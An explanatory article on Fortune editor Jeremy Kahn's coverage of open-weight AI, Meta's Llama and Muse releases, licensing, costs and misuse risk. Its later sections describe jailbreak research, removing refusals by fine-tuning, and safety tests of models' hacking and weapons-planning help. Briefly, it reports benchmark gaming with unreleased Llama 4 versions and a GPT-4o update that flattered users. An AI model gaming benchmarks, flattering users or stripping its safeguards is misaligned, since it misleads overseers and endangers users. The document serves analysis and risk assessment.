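# Jeremy Kahn on open-weight AI models and Meta's Llama releases

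## Who is Jeremy Kahn, and what does it mean to release a model's weights?

Jeremy Kahn is the AI editor of Fortune, the American business magazine, and the lead author of its newsletter Eye on AI. Since 2023 he has written repeatedly about companies that publish the weights of their AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did much to make the practice common with its Llama models, and Kahn's writing on the subject starts with them.

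According to Fortune's profile, *Jeremy Kahn*, he first worked at the magazine from 1997 to 2004. He was then managing editor of the New Republic, reported from New Delhi from 2007 to 2011, and spent eight years at Bloomberg before rejoining Fortune in 2019. He lives in London. His newsletter covers AI in business, and its readers' concerns shape his questions about open models: what they cost, what risks they pose to companies that adopt them, and what governments might do about them.

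Simon & Schuster published Kahn's first book, *Mastering AI*, on 9 July 2024. It is a general account of how AI may affect work, education, art and politics, and Publishers Weekly called it "levelheaded" about what AI can and cannot do. Kahn took book leave from the end of July 2023, planning to return in December, so he was away for much of that autumn's debate over open models.

Apart from the book, these are the main pieces in which he discusses open weights:

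- 25 July 2023: Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, asked how Meta's promise to guard unreleased weights fitted with its habit of publishing them.
- 28 July 2023: a second newsletter that week dealt with the misuse of open models.
- 23 July 2024: Kahn (2024), in *Meta’s new LLama model could be a game changer*, assessed Llama 3.1 on the day of its release.
- 4 February 2025: Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek has tilted the balance towards open source AI*, wrote about the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose free R1 model came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1.
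- 25 November 2025: Kahn (2025), in *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China’s open source AI*, reported from Kuala Lumpur on why Asian companies were choosing Chinese open models.
- 2 July 2026: Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, set the business appeal of open models against the difficulty of keeping guardrails on them.
- 18 August 2026: Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, touched on open weights while reporting a quarrel over regulation between Anthropic's chief executive and a former White House AI adviser.

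Kahn's colleagues wrote much of Fortune's other reporting on open models. Of the fifteen pieces that Fortune's *Open Source* page lists from October 2025 to August 2026, Kahn wrote two alone and co-wrote one more.

### Weights, guardrails and the API

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected simple arithmetic units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts text well. In July 2023 Kahn described weights as the numerical coefficients that determine a network's outputs, and said they allow someone else to replicate a trained model. The expense of training goes into producing them.

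Weight files can be large. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. The term is a near-synonym for weights, and Kahn used the parameter count as a rough measure of a model's size. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than one processor can hold. The 70-billion-parameter version needs about 140 gigabytes, which is consistent with Kahn's remark that two high-end Nvidia chips could run its predecessor.

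Guardrails, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, come in two forms. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, in which case the refusals are part of the weights. It can also add separate filters, often smaller models known as classifiers, that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might use it to make a model better at contracts, and someone else might use the same technique to remove the refusals.

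With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model on someone else's computers and get text back. Kahn gave two reasons why OpenAI chose this arrangement. It is harder for a company to make money from technology it gives away, or to keep a lead with it, and it is harder to stop people from using an open model to do harm.

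This arrangement gives the developer several kinds of control, the first of which is over each request. In the same newsletter, Kahn described Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that the company trained on examples of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its guardrails. Anthropic offered $15,000 to anyone who could defeat the system, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying without finding one method that worked across all ten categories of forbidden content. The filters blocked about 95% of jailbreak attempts, but they required 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse more often. The developer of a closed model can impose that trade-off on every user because every request passes through its computers.

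It can also see patterns across requests, close the account of a customer who seems to be building malware, and change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and, as Kahn reported, Anthropic had to disable both for all users. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later.

The developer loses almost all of this control once someone downloads the weights. A user who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the filters, and the developer never sees the requests and has no account to close. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works and nobody has to replace it. The licence may give the developer grounds to sue, but it does not technically prevent anyone from running the model.

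The distinction between the two kinds of access is less clear in practice, because many people who use open-weight models rent access from a cloud company instead of downloading the weights. That company can screen requests and close accounts just as OpenAI can. Kahn noticed that using the largest Llama 3.1 model through one of Meta's partners began to look a lot like using a closed model through an API, and he wondered whether the partners would let customers adjust the weights. But a host's rules bind only its own customers, and anyone with enough hardware can avoid them by running the model themselves.

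### What users gain

This same loss of control attracts many customers, because a company that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send its documents to the developer. In his report from Kuala Lumpur, Kahn wrote that many of the American and European executives he usually spoke to preferred closed models for their better performance, while the Asian executives he had just met cared more about control over data and costs. Chan Yip Pang of the investment firm Vertex Ventures told him that sellers of closed models also offer to fine-tune them on a customer's data, usually with assurances about privacy, but that "you never know what happens behind the scenes."

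Releasing a model's weights also lets other people modify it. Jinhui Yuan, the head of the Chinese hosting company SiliconFlow, told Kahn that most of his customers could beat closed models on a particular task by fine-tuning an open one on their own data. Yuan sells the hosting of open models, so he has an interest in the claim, and Kahn offered no test of it. But the general idea does not depend on Yuan. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, gave the examples of a law firm that trains a specialised model and owns the result, and of researchers who want to examine a model's inner workings, which is hard to do through an API that returns only text.

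Kahn pointed out that although the weights may be free, somebody still has to pay for the machines. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, listed prices for a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words: $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Openness does not account for the whole gap, which Gordon also attributed to cheaper electricity in China and to companies that accept thin margins to win customers.

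Open models also make a company less dependent on a single supplier, because nobody can switch off a copy it already holds. Pang told startups whose main product is an AI application that "you better jolly well control the technology stack," and that open models were the way to do it. The Fable episode strengthened this argument. Kahn wrote afterwards that customers now had to recognise that it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models (those at the highest level of capability) for anything essential. He added that more American companies were talking about open models as a result.

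However, that independence covers only the copy a user already has. A user who wants a better model next year still depends on somebody to publish one. Muse Spark, Meta's first model after it reorganised its AI research, was proprietary. Kahn (2026) reported its launch in April 2026 in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta returned to open weights that August with Glimmer, a series of smaller models that it trained on Muse Spark's outputs (Fortune, 2026), a technique known as distillation.

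### Llama from 2023 to 2024

Meta was cautious when it released the first Llama model, then styled LLaMA, in February 2023. Three months earlier, it had released Galactica, a chatbot for scientific questions, and withdrawn it after three days of criticism because it generated fake research papers and text praising the eating of crushed glass. For LLaMA, Goldman recounts, researchers had to apply for access and Meta offered no commercial licence.

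The restriction lasted a few weeks before someone leaked the full model, and copies spread across the message board 4chan and various AI communities. According to an internal Google memo that SemiAnalysis published, the leak happened at the beginning of March, and the model had not been trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or learn from human ratings of its answers. Developers usually teach models to refuse requests at those stages, so the leaked model must have had few trained-in guardrails to remove. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the files. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, later compared the attempt to contain the leak to Swiss cheese. In June, two US senators warned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in a letter that criminals could use the model for fraud and malware.

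By then developers were asking Meta for more access, and Zuckerberg settled an internal argument in their favour, partly for commercial reasons. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, publishing the weights and code but not the training data.

Kahn's newsletter a week later slightly misstates the terms of both releases. He wrote that Meta had shared the first LLaMA with research partners "under an open source license", but the licence ruled out commercial use, so it was not open source. He also described Llama 2 as available both as open-source software and under a commercial licence, but Meta issued a single community licence covering research and business. Only the very largest companies needed separate permission.

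Llama 3 followed on 18 April 2024 (Goldman 2024, *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*). Llama 3.1 came on 23 July, in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Earlier Llama models had been smaller and weaker than the best closed ones. Kahn noted that, in benchmark figures leaked the day before the release, the largest 3.1 model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by a few percentage points on a number of measures. Within eighteen months, Meta had gone from trying to keep a research model off the internet to publishing one that rivalled OpenAI's best commercial model.

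### Is Llama open source?

Meta calls the Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of the term, says they are not. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that the Llama 2 licence breaks two of the definition's rules, which forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour.

The first problem is a limit on very large companies. Robison (2023) explained in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a licence. Snapchat had about 750 million at the time, and forecasters expected TikTok to pass 830 million that year. On Robison's account, only user numbers for June 2023 counted, so a startup that later grew past the threshold would not have needed to ask,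 which suggests that Meta had existing rivals in mind. Another clause barred users from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models.

The second problem is Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, which prohibits certain uses. OSI objects that nobody can know in advance what software will be useful for. The Linux operating system ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because its licence allowed such uses. Meta's policy, by contrast, rules out work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which could be valuable. OSI argues that even requiring users to obey the law causes problems where laws conflict or are unjust.

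Robison reported that some people defend such restrictions as a way to keep AI tools from bad actors. That defence is weak when anyone can download the model, since a criminal is unlikely to be put off by breaching a licence and the companies that do read the terms are law-abiding.

Meta did not give way when OSI renewed its criticism in October 2024. Clegg told Goldman that the dispute reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl is good music, that very few models would meet the definition, and that "no one has copyright IP ownership over these two English words." He had a point about training data, which hardly any developer of a strong model discloses. But he did not answer the objection to the 700-million clause, which Meta wrote and could have left out.

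The argument changed how people talk. Kahn wrote in July 2024 that purists accused Meta of having twisted the meaning of open source beyond recognition, "hence the growing use of the term 'open model'" in its place. Goldman's reporting four months later partly supported him, with OSI noting that Google and Microsoft had dropped "open source" for such models in favour of "open weights". Kahn's own usage varied. He wrote of "open models" in the Llama 3.1 piece, used both "open source" and "open weight" in February 2025, and by July 2026 was again using "open source" for Chinese models whose weights anyone could download.

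## What did Kahn make of Meta's Llama strategy?

Kahn thought Llama 3.1 might finally let many businesses earn a return on generative AI, but he doubted they could run its largest version cheaply and expected closed models to overtake it soon. His column of 23 July 2024 is about the companies that might use the model. On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source Is the Path Forward*, on what Meta hoped to gain by giving the model away.

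### Zuckerberg's case for giving Llama away

Zuckerberg presented Meta's experience with Apple and Google as a major reason for backing open models, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. Meta reaches most phone users through app stores that the two companies control, and their rules have often limited its products. In a passage that Goldman quotes, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem".

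Independence better explains why Meta would build a model than why it would publish one, since a private model would also have freed it from OpenAI and Google. The argument for publishing relied more on other developers. If enough of them built on Llama, they would produce tools, bug fixes and refinements that Meta could use, and Llama might become the industry standard, as Linux did among operating systems. Goldman found some support for this. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, told her that more than 90% of the open models then in use derived from Llama, and the financial analyst Shweta Khajuria credited outside developers with helping Meta catch up. But Meta also expected to spend as much as $40 billion on capital projects in 2024, and neither Lambert nor Khajuria separated the effect of outside help from that of the spending.

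Zuckerberg also argued that open release would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, saw self-interest in open release too, because a good free model makes it harder for a rival to control access and charge heavily for it. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earned its money from advertising. Zuckerberg wrote that open release would undercut the revenue of companies that sell access to their models, but not Meta's. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, was unconvinced and called Meta's reasons for opening Llama "the big puzzle".

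Apart from a photo caption about democratising AI, Kahn's column leaves these motives aside.

### What companies stood to gain

The first attraction was quality, since the leaked benchmark figures put Llama 3.1 slightly ahead of GPT-4o. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) described the model only as competitive with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Being nearly as good was enough for Kahn's point, because companies that wanted an open model had previously had to accept a weaker one.

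Kahn relied on Anton McGonnell of SambaNova Systems, which sells hardware for running AI and so gains when companies run their own models, for the other two benefits. The first was distillation. An insurer, for example, could have the 405-billion-parameter model answer thousands of questions about claims and then fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on the answers. The small model would learn to imitate the large one on that narrow task and cost far less to run.

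Kahn wrote that distillation had been possible before but had often raised ethical concerns, because developers had scraped the data without consent or used poorly paid contractors to produce it. Llama 3.1 did not remove those concerns, since Meta kept its training data private. The more important change was that Meta lifted Llama 2's licence ban on using the model to improve other language models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out that many other developers forbid this in their terms of service. Meta announced the change that day, but Kahn told his readers that the commercial licence terms were not yet clear, so he missed what made McGonnell's idea safe for a company to adopt.

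McGonnell's second point was that companies could chain models together, with small models handling most queries and a large one handling only the rest. Suppose a query costs 1 cent on the small model and 10 cents on the large one, and the small model can handle 80 queries out of 100. Sending all 100 to the large model costs $10. Trying the small model first costs $1, and sending the 20 failed queries to the large model costs another $2, for a total of $3.

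The saving depends on software that can detect when the small model has failed, and one undetected bad answer could cost more than the few cents saved. The large model also does not need to be open, since a company could fine-tune a small Llama model and send the hard queries to GPT-4o.

### Could a company run the model itself?

Kahn's main reservation was that the model was too big to host easily on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, "or even a dozen of them". Whether he was right depends on how many bytes the user allocates to each parameter.

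Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the 810 gigabytes of weights in the two-byte (16-bit) format takes eleven chips. Using one byte per weight instead halves the memory required. Companies usually buy or rent these chips in machines of eight, which have 640 gigabytes in total.

| Model and format | Memory for weights | 80 GB chips for weights alone | Eight-chip machines |
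|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 405 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 810 GB | 11 | 2 |
| 405 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 405 GB | 6 | 1 |

The chips also need memory for the intermediate results that the model stores for every token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation. In the two-byte format, a dozen chips would leave 150 gigabytes for these results. That is workable, but a dozen is an awkward number because each machine holds eight chips. Meta used sixteen chips in two machines, according to its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Kahn's remark was therefore fair for the full-precision model.

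It was too pessimistic for the 8-bit version, which Meta released to fit on a single machine. Meta left the first and last layers at the higher precision, so the file is somewhat larger than 405 gigabytes, but it still fits with room to spare. vLLM (2024), which makes software for running language models, recommended this version on release day to anyone with one machine.

Rounding the weights could have made the model worse. Meta's researchers found that standard benchmarks were a poor check, because an early 8-bit version scored well on them but still produced occasional corrupted answers. They traced the fault to very large values inside the network and capped the scaling factors involved. They then used a second model, trained to rate quality, to compare 100,000 answers from the two formats. The ratings were almost the same, and the 8-bit version processed up to 50% more input in the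 same time.

People who accept more rounding of the parameters can run the smaller models with less memory. The programmer Simon Willison had run a 70-billion-parameter model on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, which requires less than one byte per parameter.

A model can fit on a machine and still be expensive to use. Kahn mentioned developers' reports that hosting the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 sometimes cost more than paying OpenAI for the stronger GPT-4. This can happen because a company pays for a rented machine by the hour, even when it is idle, while OpenAI charges by the token.

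NVIDIA measured a top speed of about 400 output tokens a second, or about 1.44 million an hour, for the 8-bit model on eight of its newer H200 chips, with inputs of 2,048 tokens. At an assumed rental price of $24 an hour for the machine, a million output tokens would cost about $17, including processing the inputs. If requests kept the machine busy only a tenth of the time, the same million would cost about $167. Long documents also raise the cost, since speed fell to about 50 tokens a second with inputs of 120,000 tokens.

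Meta replied to the general worry about cost by citing tests in which Llama models had some of the lowest prices per token in the industry. Both accounts can be true, because a hosting company that keeps its machines busy can charge little, while a single firm with irregular demand may pay a great deal.

### Renting an open model

Kahn's second reservation was that companies would need "rare technical expertise" to divide the work among many chips and combine the results. Meta conceded that a model of this size was challenging for the average developer. It offered help through more than 25 partners, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Databricks, which would host the model or sell services around it.

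This arrangement reminded Kahn of a closed model behind an API. His worry about whether customers could still adjust the weights follows from the costs above. A host makes money by serving many customers from one copy of the model. Customers can still modify the model, but one who changes all 405 billion parameters needs a separate copy and has to pay for a machine to hold it.

Even so, Kahn underrated one advantage of renting an open model. A customer who dislikes Amazon's price can move to another host and keep the same model, a choice OpenAI's customers don't have. Competition among hosts should push prices towards the cost of running the machines. It does less to spread power more widely, as Zuckerberg hoped, because several of the largest hosts were technology giants that already dominated cloud computing.

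Kahn added a short warning that open weights make misuse easier, and then turned to the market.

### How Kahn's forecasts turned out

Kahn expected stronger closed models to supersede Llama 3.1 soon, citing work under way at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This fairly safe prediction was correct. In the summer of 2026, the analyst firm RedMonk still found closed models ahead on several measures. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first two places on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and Moonshot's open Kimi K3 came third, about 12% behind second place. K3 came tenth on a broader set of practical tasks. But open models often came first on some tests of long-running work.

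RedMonk argues that the remaining gap matters less than whether a model is good enough, and that K3 had passed the level at which closed models became much more useful in late 2025. Kahn was more concerned about the gap in November 2025, when he put it at 8% between closed and Chinese open models on important coding benchmarks. He wrote that for some tasks, a difference of that size could decide whether a product was reliable enough to deploy at scale. Errors matter less when a person checks an assistant's drafts than when software acts unsupervised, so a company might reasonably use both open and closed models.

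His second, more tentative forecast was that AI startups would struggle to survive as independent developers of general-purpose models, and that perhaps only the biggest technology companies, "or those closely associated with them", could keep advancing the state of the art. He named Mistral, H and Cohere among the startups at risk.

The forecast fits the United States reasonably well, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on large corporate investors, but it fits China badly. Moonshot and DeepSeek are startups that have stayed close to the frontier. They have had other help, though, and RedMonk notes that China supports its model developers through means such as an $8 billion national AI fund. Kahn was right that developing these models takes a rich backer, but he did not allow for the backer being a government. He also gave no hint that Meta might fall behind despite its money.

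Kahn's third forecast was that AI would keep getting cheaper per unit of output, even as companies' total spending on it rose. Prices fell. By August 2026 Meta offered a version of its Muse Spark 1.2 model for 20 cents per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts*, though customers had to let Meta use their data to get that price. The best models, such as Anthropic's Fable, still cost far more. Companies still worried about their bills, and Amazon's chief technology officer told Fortune in July 2026 that they were moving to cheaper open models to control costs. Kahn had hoped that cheaper output would bring more companies a return on their investment, but lower prices alone don't show that it did.

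### Meta's strategy after Llama 3.1

Zuckerberg had said that Meta's models would have to stay open "generation after generation" if they were to become the standard. The next generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and disappointed many users. Kahn's published comments on it seem to date from a year later, when he wrote that critics had "widely panned" it "as a dud" and called the episode a fiasco. He also recalled that Meta had admitted using special, unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores.

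The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released ranked 32nd on the LMArena leaderboard that April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests, but struggle with* (2025). The Decoder cautions against reading much into the rank, since the differences in score were often tiny and some older models ranked above widely used Anthropic models. The benchmark affair probably hurt Meta more than the rank did, because the company needed developers to trust it. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

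Meta reorganised its AI work that summer. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. In July Zuckerberg published a memo on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), saying that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source." Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, read this as a possible retreat from Zuckerberg's essay of the year before, but noted that he had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large enough change in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

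Zuckerberg denied that much had changed. He told investors that Meta had always released some models and kept others private, Smith reported in *The Morning After*. This was true, but Meta had previously published its best language models, and the memo gave it a reason to stop. Kahn does not seem to have commented on the memo.

In November 2025 Kahn described Meta as "the only significant American player" in open frontier models and said that the United States needed to do far more. This description was out of date, because OpenAI had released an open-weight reasoning model in two sizes that August (Goldman, 2025). The only other American developer Kahn's column mentioned was IBM. Even if OpenAI's open models were not at the frontier, by then it was hard to say that Llama 4 was.

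Five months later Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Kahn called it "even more proprietary" than the models its rivals sold, because at first it ran only in Meta's own products and in a private trial for selected partners. He reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. His article treats the closed release as a drawback for users and does not revisit Zuckerberg's reasons for openness. One of those reasons, in 2024, was that free weights cost Meta no revenue because it did not depend on selling access. That argument weakened when Meta later began to charge for Muse Spark, because if the weights were free, any company could host the model and compete with Meta.

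Meta nevertheless returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that the weights came out that day, although RedMonk described them as still to come. Meta chose the Apache licence, a standard open-source software licence that, unlike Llama's, sets no limit on very large companies.

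In a 6,500-word essay published alongside the release, Zuckerberg repeated that a few companies should not control powerful AI, and added that American open models had to beat Chinese ones. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again, as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes battle*, Nolan (2026) suggested that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nolan covered the launch for Fortune, and Kahn seems to have published nothing about Glimmer.

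On the same day, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Meta did so on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. By then Meta had already released version 1.3, on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). It was also keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Llama 3.1 had been Meta's best model when Meta published it, but Muse Spark Open was an older one.

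The new model also changes the hardware problem that Kahn described. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, about twice that of the largest Llama 3.1. At one byte per parameter, the weights would again fill eleven 80-gigabyte chips. But the model uses only 42 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 used all 405 billion, so it needs roughly a tenth of the calculation, though more memory. Meta says it can run on high-end Apple desktop computers.

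## Why did Kahn think open weights make misuse easier?

In his newsletter of 28 July 2023, Kahn reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found a way past the guardrails of nearly every leading chatbot, and that it worked most reliably when a model's weights were available. He called the finding a "serious blow" to open-source AI and doubted that businesses would build on such models.

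Two of the researchers, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, told him it was no reason to stop releasing open models. They argued that open models let independent researchers find flaws, and that attackers with enough money could build their own models.

### How serious was the blow?

Kahn's doubt makes the most sense for a company that offers a public chatbot. If a bank builds its assistant on an open model, an attacker can download the same model and test attacks in private before trying them on the bank. With a closed model, the developer may notice the attempts and block the attacker's account.

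But closed chatbots had the same weakness to a lesser degree, so a company that avoided Llama because of it would have had no secure model to buy instead. A company could also put its own filters around an open model, and a customer who sees only the chat window cannot remove them. Many businesses used open models anyway, as Kahn found in Kuala Lumpur in 2025.

A more lasting difference is that developers can't roll back an open-weight model everywhere once somebody finds a flaw. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It has no way to do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million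 times a month.

This also limits the researchers' first argument. Open weights do help outsiders study models, and Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. But finding a flaw does less good when people who want to exploit it can keep the old version.

The second argument is stronger when the attackers are spies than when they are ordinary criminals. Meta used more than 16,000 H100 chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. A government could afford that, but a gang of fraudsters could not, so a free download gives the gang a model it could never have made.

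Kolter also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues. They treat open release as valuable and set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing its risks, which is consistent with what Kolter told Kahn. They also warn that open-weight models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly."

### Kahn's warning about Llama 3.1

A year later, Kahn's concern had shifted from the companies using a model to the people its misuse might harm. In his Llama 3.1 column, he wrote that more capable models are generally more dangerous because they would make it easier for criminals and others to get recipes for biological or chemical weapons, write malicious software, or automate disinformation, phishing and fraud. He added that a sophisticated AI developer could easily remove any guardrails Meta had built in, and that Meta had not released any results from safety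 tests of the model.

Kahn was right about the guardrails, and may have understated the problem. Removing a model's trained-in refusals takes some skill, but users can download a model that someone else has already altered. Casper and colleagues found thousands of open-weight text models that had been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also weaken guardrails by accident. Researchers have found that even training on harmless examples can make a model more willing to produce harmful answers, so a law firm that adapts Llama to contracts might unintentionally weaken the model's guardrails. Some of these experiments used the fine-tuning services that developers offer for closed models, so closed models share part of the problem. However, the developer of a closed model can inspect the training examples and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

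### What Meta had tested

Kahn was wrong that Meta had revealed no results. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, came out the same day as his column and reports several safety tests, including two on whether the model helped people plan or carry out attacks. He may have written the paragraph before he could read the paper, since he also called the licence terms unclear.

The first of these studies covered cyberattacks. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each volunteer attempted a simulated hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both internet access and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither group completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model.

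The second study concerned chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, covering every stage from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had moderate scientific or operational experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model connected to web search, tools for running code and hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

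Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher overall, or when Meta looked separately at chemical and biological scenarios or at the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

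Meta also tested whether the models could attack a computer without human help. It gave them control of one virtual machine and had them target another with known vulnerabilities. The largest model was good at finding open ports and network services, but it failed to break in on any of its 23 runs.

In a phishing test, a second language model judged whether Llama had persuaded a simulated victim. It rated 14% of the 405-billion-parameter version's attempts as successful, compared with 24% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The more capable model did worse, so Kahn's link between capability and danger is only a tendency, which is consistent with his use of the word "generally".

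### Marginal risk

The two studies with human participants were attempts to measure marginal risk, the harm people could do with a released model beyond what they could already do with closed models, web search and other tools. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little if a search engine turns up good examples in a minute. In his paragraph, Kahn lists what a bad actor could do with Llama 3.1, but he does not ask how much of this the same person could have done without it.

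Meta's results on that question count against the more alarming parts of Kahn's list, at least for this model. But the cyber study had only 31 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect. Every volunteer did the first challenge without Llama and the second with it, so practice may have made Llama look more useful than it was. Even so, Meta found no clear gain.

A greater weakness is that the paper describes no trial in which Meta gave people a version fine-tuned for attacks. Casper and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models need to test them after deliberate tampering, because a serious attacker would tamper with them. People can also keep building better tools around a model after its release, so results from release-day tests may soon be out of date.

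The risk an open release adds also depends on what it is compared with. Meta compared Llama with the internet alone. Compared with a closed model of the same ability, an open model adds little risk if the closed model's guardrails are weak, but much more if they are strong. Once one capable open model is available, a second adds little risk, so each release in a series could look harmless by this measure even though together they raised the risk considerably.

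### Can safeguards survive release?

According to Casper and colleagues, anyone can undo an open model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They think developers can at best make the work so burdensome that fewer people manage it.

One method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. A user then has to teach the model the missing subject, which is harder than training it to stop refusing. Several teams have used filtering to reduce models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and that knowledge is hard to restore with a few examples. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found its version ineffective on gpt-oss.

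Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of technical knowledge. It does less to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method could work for hacking. Attackers and defenders need much the same skills, so a model that cannot find security flaws is also not much use to the people who have to fix them.

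This makes it harder to group Kahn's examples together. A developer might be able to release a model that knows little about pathogens and still writes good software, but it would be much harder to release one that writes excellent software and can't help someone write malware.

Some developers of open models accept the general concern. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) acknowledges that open models carry real misuse risks and that a release can't be undone. The company, which released two open-weight models that summer, proposes testing each model and expanding access in stages before publishing the weights.

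### The change in cyber capabilities

Llama 3.1 could not break into a vulnerable machine in Meta's tests, but the best open models of 2026 were far better at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on individual cyber skills and longer simulated attacks. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

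The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities comparable to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and that users who hosted the model themselves could bypass its safeguards.

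An open model could be close to the frontier on average and still lack some of the abilities of closed models. In July, CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, 41 tasks that require a model to turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved it, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. Even so, CAISI found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2.

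Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. It had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only those two beat it. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk and at first gave access only to selected security partners.

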